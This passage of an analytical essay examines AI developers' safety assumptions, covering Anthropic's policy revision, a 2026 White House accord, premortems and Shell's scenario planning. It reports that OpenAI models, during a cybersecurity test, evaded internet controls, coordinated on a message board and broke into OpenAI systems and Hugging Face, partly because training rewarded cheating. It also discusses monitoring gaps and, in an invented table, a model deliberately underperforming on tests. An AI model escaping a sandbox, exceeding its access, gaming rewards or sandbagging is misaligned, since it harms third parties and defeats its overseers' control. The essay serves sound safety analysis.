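Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies. He defended flexible rules on much the same grounds as Anthropic, and argued that people should judge each revision on its merits. He thought that waiting to revise the policy until a threshold was about to apply would have been worse, because rivals would have learned that a company can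 drop its safety rules as soon as they become inconvenient.

This answers the narrow charge, since Anthropic had reserved the right to change its mind. It is a less convincing answer to people who relied on the impression that the company had bound itself, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Under the escape clause in METR's original proposal, a company that carried on because its rivals did would also have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because a company in the zone of ambiguity would not know whether its work was unsafe. Under the new policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with high-risk models, it must publish how its risks compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This disclosure is useful, but much less likely to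 alarm anyone than a statement that the work is no longer safe.

Anthropic and Karnofsky also explain the timing differently. The company attributes the revision to the ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements it could hardly meet alone. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by then, and that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design. If so, Anthropic took about a year to act on a senior adviser's view that part of its plan had failed.

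### Did governments stay slow?

Anthropic replaced its old expectation with a more pessimistic one. It wrote in February that winning effective government action was "proving to be a long-term project" and would not happen by itself as models became more capable or crossed thresholds. It added that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated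 it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that the accord is voluntary. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Cooperation between governments looked less likely. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal at the start of October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Later that month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still urged governments to act.

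Anthropic's revised expectation therefore held on the point that mattered most to its plan. The accord created no binding federal rule, let alone the help with security that the highest thresholds would require. The expectation was less accurate about how attentive politicians would be. The accord also fits Karnofsky's prediction that governments would find it much easier to require what developers already do than something new, since some of the signatories already worked with outside evaluators.

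Anthropic originally hoped that evidence from thresholds would prompt governments to act, and Astra's Critical rating on 1 September was that kind of evidence. But Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures in which models attacked real organisations. These events came too close together to separate their effects, but visible harm seems to have influenced politicians more than test results did. State officials were also responding to harm. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

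### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a difficult cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and shared what they found with one another. To look for answers to the test, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Nobody had told the models to do this. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, for a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. The test itself was another cause. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents (copies of a model working on their own) discussed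 with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more, so the break-in did not raise their scores. A few agents declined to take part.

OpenAI also published a technical report, from which one can reconstruct who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. | An internal team saw examples of both. |
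| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. | Responders traced it to agents taking the cybersecurity test and using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of a shared research service. | OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had taken control of the service. The leaders in charge were unaware of the message board and of what the messages meant. |
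| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed. | Staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not detect it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in the day before. | OpenAI wrote as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the test and investigate. | On 20 July, staff connected their own models to the break-in. |

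OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left behind, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of a break-in at the company. This exchange revealed the connection, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

The leaders who responded to the incident of 5 July treated it as an ordinary security fault, and by that standard they did quite well. They took the damaged service offline, cancelled the agents' access and told the software's maker about the flaw. But fixing a fault does not change what the models are inclined to do, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. A team elsewhere in the company had seen the same behaviour six weeks earlier, so, as before Pearl Harbor, different people held different parts of the evidence.

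The decision of 27 June is harder to blame on scattered evidence, because the responders had found the message board and knew which test the activity came from. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms. It is difficult to say how bad a mistake this was without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying announcement it writes that they should have.

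### What OpenAI had been watching

OpenAI was already monitoring its models before the incident, partly by checking their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated on its own staff's use of its most advanced models and on the training of those models by reinforcement learning. It considered these activities the riskiest because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It left some other runs in which a model could use tools unmonitored, including the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in.

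That ranking was partly sensible, since models used by staff may have access to the company's real code and data, while a test takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. But OpenAI had also removed several protections from the models it was testing, so that the results would show their full ability. It later built a test of how often a model tries to attack the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI had therefore put its least restrained models where it was watching less closely, and relied on the sandbox to contain them.

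OpenAI's capability thresholds gave little warning either. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical for cyberattacks, and describes the research model as comparable to it in scale. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The company immediately paused the use of advanced models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after a review. By 25 July it had shut down the research model and others derived from it. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, added that the company was pausing any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security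 rules.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs, which may help explain why it had not monitored everything before. On 27 June the test had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Now, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

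The break-in was only one reason for rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching levels that were hypothetical then. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. It wanted a framework that covered training as well as release and took account of the environment in which a model runs. OpenAI would have had to make some of these changes for Astra anyway, because the rules for Critical models were unfinished.

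### A mistaken expectation, or ordinary carelessness?

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI was wrong about where danger would arise. Its staff saw a test as a way to learn about a danger, and did not plan enough for the possibility that the test itself would be dangerous. The placement of the monitors fits this reading, as does the 17 July message, in which OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a possible victim.

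The technical report also supports this. In it, OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or will be slowed by the limits of human attention.

The other reading is that OpenAI knew about the danger and was careless. It had published a threshold for cyberattacks in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved their scores on a set of hacking challenges from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and that the company warned future models might reach the High level. OpenAI was running the test in July because it expected its models to be good at hacking. Outsiders had also expected trouble. Just after the disclosure, Fortune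 (2026) wrote that safety researchers had been warning of such incidents for years.

People inside the company had warned about its security in general. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

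Two employees gave a more specific warning months before the break-in. In emails seen by the New York Times, they told senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's partial reprint of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

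*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognises that it needs to improve faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who often criticises OpenAI, blamed poor security and sloppy training that had left models inclined to behave this way. He said other developers were not much better.

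A further charge, that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, deserves little weight. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI did so in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper was right, a change in July could not explain what staff missed in May and June.

Asking what would have prevented the break-in helps to choose between the two readings. If information had flowed perfectly at OpenAI but its expectations had been the same, the leaders who dealt with the 5 July incident would have known about the message board and might well have kept the tests closed for longer. But the 27 June responders already knew about the board and let the test continue, so better communication might not have been enough.

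If OpenAI had communicated just as badly but had expected tests to be dangerous, it would have monitored them. The company calculates that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because by then OpenAI had studied the incident and made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. But even a weaker monitor would have had many chances to catch the agents, since they spent days discussing their plans in writing.

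The employees' emails don't fit either reading neatly. Executives had heard the objection, so they can't have been unaware of it. But citing the release schedule is a good answer only if a poorly monitored test is not very dangerous, and they may have believed that. Managers in a hurry have a strong reason to believe this and little reason to examine it.

OpenAI's mistake was therefore quite narrow. It expected its models to become capable hackers and some of them to misbehave, but it seems not to have expected a misbehaving model to hack its way out of a test. That explains why the monitors were missing. Haste and poor communication better explain why nobody halted the tests for more than two days in the six weeks between the first observation and the escape of 8 July.

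Similar incidents at other companies give the first reading some support. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also found their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and the Chinese summary adds Google. Four companies are unlikely to have had the same breakdown in communication, but they could easily have shared an assumption about tests. They also share the pressure to release models quickly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

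### A written belief and an unwritten one

Anthropic's published policy stated what the company would do at each threshold, so the company and its critics could compare the plan with what happened. OpenAI's belief about tests was mostly implicit in where it put its monitors, and the company explained its reasoning publicly only after the break-in. An outsider could have inferred part of that belief from the framework, because most of the safeguards took effect only at release. The two employees who wrote to executives had noticed the gap without any such exercise.

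Anthropic had put its belief in writing, yet it took about a year to revise its policy, while OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks. The main difference was the evidence. OpenAI's belief failed in public over a few days, and the failure harmed another company. Anthropic's belief never failed on any particular day, because Anthropic had set no date by which governments should have responded and no test result that would count as a clear crossing. Believers in the plan could always say that the decisive evidence was coming, just as the CIA's analysts could always say that the Shah had not yet felt threatened.

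OpenAI had something close to signposts in the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which were observable events that pointed to models acting outside their limits. But it lacked a clear rule about who had to respond to such an alert and who could stop a run. It has since promised to write one.

Publishing a belief also exposes a company to criticism. People could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise only because it had made one, whereas OpenAI had not publicly promised to monitor every test. Karnofsky worries that if critics treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will become afraid to admit mistakes. Companies may also promise less, which would leave outsiders with fewer beliefs to check.

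Writing down some of its assumptions also did not help Anthropic find the others. It had spent more than two years checking its beliefs about thresholds and governments against events, but it did not learn that its own models had broken into real systems during tests until after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

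## Do premortems find risks that ordinary planning misses?

Anthropic wrote down some of its assumptions but overlooked others. A team can look for overlooked assumptions with little effort by running a premortem, an exercise in which it supposes its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions at work, described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

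*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that AI developers' safety frameworks already mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to look for risks, but no systematic method for finding hazards. A premortem is therefore worth adding only if it works better than an ordinary meeting of well-informed people.

### Klein's procedure

A team holds a premortem once it knows the plan but before work begins. The steps are as follows:

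1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally leave out as impolitic.
4. The leader goes round the room, starting with the project manager. Each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the lists run out.
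5. The project manager later reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Anyone who raises a problem in an ordinary meeting is criticising colleagues' work and may look disloyal. In a premortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, and the task is to explain why it failed. Klein said in *Strategic decisions*, a 2010 McKinsey Quarterly interview, that a premortem also lets people show how clever they are by finding a problem nobody else has thought of.

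Writing before talking probably helps too. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist interviewed alongside Klein, gave the example of people guessing how many coins are in a jar. The average improves as more people guess, but only if they guess independently. If they hear each other, the first guess influences the rest.

Klein's best example is a premortem on software for planning military air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a lengthy kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already created a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

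People can stay quiet even when they have little to lose. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, recalls a class in which Klein gave participants a plan to review. Nobody spoke when he asked for comments, although McDermott had noticed some oddities.

However, a premortem is not anonymous. A software manager at Nokia who read out "the operating system was two years late" would still have said it in front of the people who could cut his responsibilities.

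### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight, imagining that a future event has already happened, "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Managers' guides often repeat this claim, but the study did not measure that effect.

Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, and varied both when an event took place and whether it was certain. To illustrate, "Why might the project fail next year?" is about an uncertain future event, while "It is next year and the project has failed. Why?" makes the failure both certain and past. Separating the two effects also requires a question about a certain future event, such as "The project will definitely fail next year. Why?"

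Taking an event as certain led people to give longer explanations, with a higher proportion of specific occurrences. Looking backward made little difference. A second experiment suggested that the effect of certainty was not simply due to people spending more time on their explanations.

Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that the 30% was roughly the increase in the number of reasons people gave. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results don't support the word "correctly". If someone gives 13 reasons instead of ten, the extra three may be real dangers or far-fetched ones.

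### Are the extra risks any good?

The largest set of field data comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, covers 39 premortems there. Each took about three hours, and staff identified 1,232 risks across them. Projects entered 425 risks in their official registers, of which 313 (74%) came from premortems. Staff found the rest later by reviewing each part of a project in turn.

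EFCOG concluded that premortems were far more efficient than other techniques. But the premortem came first, when the obvious risks had yet to be identified, and an ordinary discussion held at the same point might have found just as many. The later reviews also found about the same proportion of serious risks, so the premortems had missed some serious ones.

Gallop's doctoral thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes an experiment that gives better evidence about quality. According to Collins, the experiment randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method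 had produced them. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and were better at naming the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the scenario. This second result is the most impressive in the literature because it compares the risks a team predicted with problems that actually occurred.

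This result still comes from one scenario and only about 20 teams, and brainstorming may be a weak baseline. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites earlier research in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people working alone. Some of the premortem's advantage could therefore come from having people write silently, which a team could do without imagining a failure.

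### Does lower confidence mean better judgement?

The best-supported effect of premortems is that they make people less confident in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or used no special method. Confidence fell most after the premortem, by about twice as much as after either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

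Klein was testing a method he invented, but others have found similar results. Keysor and colleagues gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, but a study that small could easily miss a difference. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence too, especially compared with imagining success.

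Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The students never saw anyone carry out the flu plan, so we can't tell whether they were. A premortem could also make people doubt a good plan, perhaps by deliberately producing something like the hindsight effect that Fischhoff found.

Confidence also depends on how hard the exercise is. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either three or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. The students' confidence depended on how easily the thoughts came as well as on their content. A student who struggles to think of 12 ways to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. A leader who demands a very long list of ways to fail could therefore reassure the team by accident.

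### Do teams change their plans?

Gallop's expert panel judged that premortem teams proposed more effective changes to the torpedo plan, but those teams had no budget to defend or product to deliver. Evidence from teams with something at stake is less encouraging. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams on a year-long project to make a video game. On average, each team named 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching stories, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

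Gandhi found no difference between conditions in whether people took action to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction. Those who did a premortem were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Much of a basketball result is outside a forecaster's control, but a similar habit would be harmful in an AI developer, which would not learn much about its own monitoring if it blamed every imagined disaster on reckless rivals or slow governments.

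Some evidence does favor premortems. When teams of Army cadets used them before short field exercises, they committed fewer fouls than when they used a standard military method, and they took no longer. But cadets can change a plan for the next half hour much more easily than a company can change its plans after ordering its computing power and promising a release date.

Kahneman guessed that a premortem would lead to small changes that everyone recognised as improvements, but would not usually make people abandon a plan they were about to adopt. He also said that executives loved the premortem, though they rarely want to apply his other ideas because doing so invites people to question their judgement. Perhaps they love it because it seldom makes them give up a plan.

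### An invented premortem on the threshold rule

Suppose a developer has a rule that a model below every capability threshold is acceptable to release. Shortly before releasing such a model, it brings together testers, engineers, a salesperson and someone who handles misuse reports. The leader of the meeting says, "It is December 2027. Our model has contributed to a disaster. It was below every threshold when we released it. What happened?" The answers below are hypothetical.

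| Failure the team might name | Assumption behind the rule | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of people each used the model for a small attack, and the total damage was enormous. | Danger depends on how much the model helps one person, whatever the number of users. | Confirmed misuse doubles in three months while test scores stay the same. |
| A customer connected the model to laboratory equipment that testers had never given it. | Testers use the model much as customers will. | A customer completes a task that testers had recorded as beyond the model. |
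| A hundred copies, working together, did what one copy could not. | Testing one copy is enough. | A group of copies passes a dangerous-capability test that a single copy fails. |
| The model did badly in tests on purpose. | Test scores reveal ability. | The model does much better when testers disguise the same task as ordinary work. |
| Minor updates after release added up to a large improvement. | The model in use is still the model that staff tested. | Scores on a short monthly test rise by more than an agreed amount. |
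| The harm was of a kind that no threshold covered. | The list of dangers is complete. | Staff cannot match two serious incidents in one quarter to any danger on the list. |

The first three failures come from how people use the model, so a test of the model alone could easily miss them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says analysts still need a systematic way to consider how a developer deploys a model and how people interact with it, as well as what the model can do.

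The table also suggests why a premortem tends to produce small changes. Staff could deal with the updates by repeating the full tests whenever the monthly score rises too far, and with the customer's equipment by spending perhaps a few weeks testing the model with more tools. But if many small attacks can add up to a disaster, the threshold rule is inadequate, and the developer needs a limit on the total harm it will accept. A project manager reviewing the list probably has no authority to make that change and is likely to make the easier ones first.

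### Familiar failures and lists that bind nobody

Anyone who follows AI safety could have named most of the failures in the table, and a real team might do no better. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that some people write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while others independently estimate the odds, as an insurer's underwriters would. The separation makes sense because inventing a disaster and judging its likelihood are different skills, but their support for it comes from a theoretical model.

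A simpler remedy is to invite outsiders. EFCOG recommends adding "wild card" members with broad experience but no direct connection to the project. They are useful only if their expectations differ from the team's. A researcher from a rival AI developer would know different secrets but might well share the belief that tests are safe.

Asking an AI model for ideas would be easy, but there is reason to doubt that it would find the assumptions that matter most. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. Models might still be good at premortems, which involve explaining a failure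 rather than predicting one's own disagreements.

Reber and colleagues got much better results by generating many forecasts and comparing them. But this method finds only the assumptions on which forecasts differ, so it misses any that every forecast shares. A team whose members compare their lists has the same problem, which makes a default future that everyone holds the hardest thing for either method to find.

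Finding the risk may not be enough. If OpenAI had held a premortem in the spring of 2026, someone would probably have mentioned the poorly monitored tests. Two employees had already warned executives about them. A premortem might have shown the executives that more colleagues were worried, but it would not have obliged them to delay anything.

Some teams avoid keeping a list of the failures they imagine. Jim Miller and Todd Rosenblum used premortems on American defence strategies, and in a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts Miller's team always learned something new. But *Conducting a pre-mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) explains that they worked quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. They feared that opponents inside the government would use the results to attack a plan, or that someone would leak them. AI developers have a similar reason to be discreet because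 they face lawsuits and subpoenas. Without a record of the failures a team imagined, however, nobody can check for the signposts a year later.

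## Do scenario exercises change what planners expect?

Unlike a premortem, which starts from a plan's failure, a scenario exercise starts from the world around the plan. Planners describe several futures and work out how the plan would fare in each. The most famous exercises took place at Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s, just before the price of oil quadrupled. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites an American government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. Much of the method's reputation therefore depends on what happened at Shell.

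### Why Shell's first scenarios changed nothing

In January 1971, Shell's planners wrote a paper on how much oil-producing governments would take from each barrel exported. The paper did not allow for an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). Jefferson became Shell's chief economist three years after the planners wrote it.

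That year the company also tried scenarios. Pierre Wack's team wrote four. The first came almost unchanged from the existing planning system and contained no surprises. In another, producing countries tripled their tax on oil. In a third, economic growth halved, and in a fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. They covered a wide range of futures, and each was internally consistent, but top managers could not think of anything to do with them.

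Wack attributed this to the scenarios, which gave Shell's managers several possible numbers and no way to judge between them. He did not think the managers feared uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling a well that might be dry. But when they compared a site in Brazil with one in the North Sea, they could use geological theories, surveys and similar rock formations.

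The planners therefore looked for parts of the future that were already settled. Wack's analogy was that once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within about two days and Benares several days later. In the oil market, Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so its government would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would erode the money it saved but not the oil it left in the ground. The planners found no country with both ample reserves and a use for all the money, so no producer had a good reason to pump as much oil as Shell expected to sell.

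### The three miracles

In September 1972, the team showed top managers six new scenarios. Three assumed that oil supplies would be disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other three assumed that the world would have enough oil, and the planners wrote these mainly to show how hard that would be to achieve.

The most effective was the "three-miracles" scenario, which spelled out what would have to happen for Shell's expected future to arrive:

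- Explorers would have to find enormous new reserves in every major oil region at once. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region taken separately.
- Producing countries would have to run down their only valuable resource to suit their customers.
- Nothing could go wrong, because there would be no spare capacity to make up for a war, an accident or an unusually cold winter.

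Some arithmetic shows why this was persuasive. If there were only three regions, and success in one did not affect the others, the chance of the first miracle would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A manager who generously gave each of the other two miracles an even chance would put the chance of all three at about 0.7%. Managers could follow this reasoning without accepting the planners' view of the future, because it relied only on what their own view required.

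Top managers responded by extending scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and by agreeing to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. The planners then presented the scenarios to the next level of managers and thought they had won many of them over. Within months they found, in what Wack called a shock, that no more than a third of Shell's important decision-making centres were acting on the scenarios.

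For the 1973 scenarios, the team made the disruption its standard case. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the old world lasted another five or fifteen years, so that managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early. As an invented example, suppose cancelling a refinery would cost Shell $100 million in lost profit if the old world continued, while building it would lose $400 million if the disruption came. Cancelling is the better choice whenever the chance of disruption is above one in five, so a manager could still expect the old world to continue and yet change the plan.

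Planners told the managers who ran oil fields that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that their business would become a low-growth industry. In October 1973, Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo.

### How much did the scenarios cause?

Wack concedes that the events of October 1973 soon removed any doubts managers still had. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo, which would have persuaded almost anybody. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work at Shell, write that six scenarios came out in January 1973 and two more, about an energy shortage, nine months later. If so, the last two had at most a few weeks to influence anyone before the embargo.

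The scenarios also underestimated the size of the shock. According to Jefferson, the highest price in the January 1973 set was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the Gulf producers' official price was $11.65. He also dates the planners' best-known image, of a canoeist approaching "the Rapids", to October 1974, a year later than Wack's article does. One of them may have misremembered. If Jefferson's date is right, the image may have helped managers make sense of the crisis but could not have prepared them for it, which would be much less impressive.

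The clearest example of scenarios affecting a large investment before the embargo turned out badly for Shell. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power growing at oil's expense. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later said his planners' work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company with a new gas-cooled reactor design. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought out its share in 1981.

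Shell may have benefited more after the embargo. Managers in dozens of countries now had a common way of talking about the oil market, which made it easier to let each national company respond in its own way. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell also sold its surplus oil in 1981, when competitors were stockpiling because of the war between Iran and Iraq. Prices then collapsed. The decision to sell was excellent, but it may have come from something other than the scenarios, including luck.

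In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) questions whether Shell's scenarios directly affected its strategy or financial success. Two articles that Shell insiders published in 1979 and 1980 describe scenarios as a fairly ordinary planning tool and do not mention Wack. His reputation as a visionary grew from the late 1980s, largely through the business journalist Art Kleiner, who also ghostwrote books for two former Shell planners. By then, some former Shell planners were selling scenario exercises as consultants.

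Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, agrees that the legend is inflated but finds evidence in Wack's papers that his work did influence Shell. British government archives suggest that it also influenced how Edward Heath's government understood the energy crisis. But other oil companies were giving governments similar warnings, and BP had foreseen as early as 1967 that producing countries might restrict supply, so planners could evidently anticipate supply problems without Shell's method.

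Shell also had its own reasons for talking to governments, as it hoped that importing countries that saved energy would be less likely to nationalise oil or interfere with the companies that sold it. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) argues from Shell's archives that the main purpose of the scenarios was to project futures in which oil companies would prosper. Andersson finds that they repeatedly contrast a harmonious world led by markets with a chaotic one dominated by governments. A scenario that a company writes to persuade outsiders is close to an official future, and it may reveal little about what the company's managers expect.

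Scenarios changed some investments at Shell, gave its managers a shared language and helped its planners get a hearing from ministers. They did not reliably change what the company did, even when they were most famous. In the 1980s, top managers largely ignored them, and the programme has nearly been shut down at least three times.

### Experiments on students and experts

Shell had no comparison group, so nobody can say what it would have done without scenarios. Experiments can answer narrower questions.

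Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, tested in 1993 whether scenarios make people less certain. He asked management students for ranges that they were, say, 90% sure contained the right answer. Working with scenarios generally made the ranges wider, which is usually an improvement because people tend to give ranges that are much too narrow. But scenarios that the students found far-fetched could make the ranges narrower, perhaps because dismissing an absurd future made them more confident in their own expectation. A facilitator who tries to shock a team could therefore make the team more confident in its default future.

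People tend to prefer a plan that saves 70% of a company's jobs to one that loses 30% of them, although the two are identical. In a 2013 experimental study of this framing effect, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that wording had less influence on management students who had gone through a full scenario exercise. Those students also made better decisions, by the researchers' measure. This is useful, but it is harder to notice an assumption that everyone in the room shares than to see through a misleading description.

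In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments in which working experts judged long-range investments in freight transport before and after assessing them against scenarios. After assessing an investment in a single scenario, experts tended to favour it more if it did well there and less if it did badly. Using several scenarios did not consistently make them more or less confident, which casts doubt on how far Schoemaker's result applies outside a classroom. But using several scenarios did make them more inclined to choose flexible investments, which a planner can adapt later.

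These experts knew their field, yet their views still moved toward whichever scenario they had just read. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore strongly influence the result. If an AI developer had a safety plan suited to a race and tested it only against futures in which rivals race ahead, it would probably come to like the plan better.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports the experiment closest to the problem of a default future. It used a business simulation that players could win only by abandoning a strategy that had worked. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The effect depended on how well they had been doing beforehand. The scenarios changed what players did as well as what they said, which is encouraging, but players could switch strategies without laying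 anybody off or cancelling a contract for computing power.

Evidence from real companies is weaker. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large firms that found formal work on the future helped them notice and interpret change. But firms that pay for such work have a reason to think well of it, and well-run firms may simply be more likely to do it.

### When a story makes the future seem too likely

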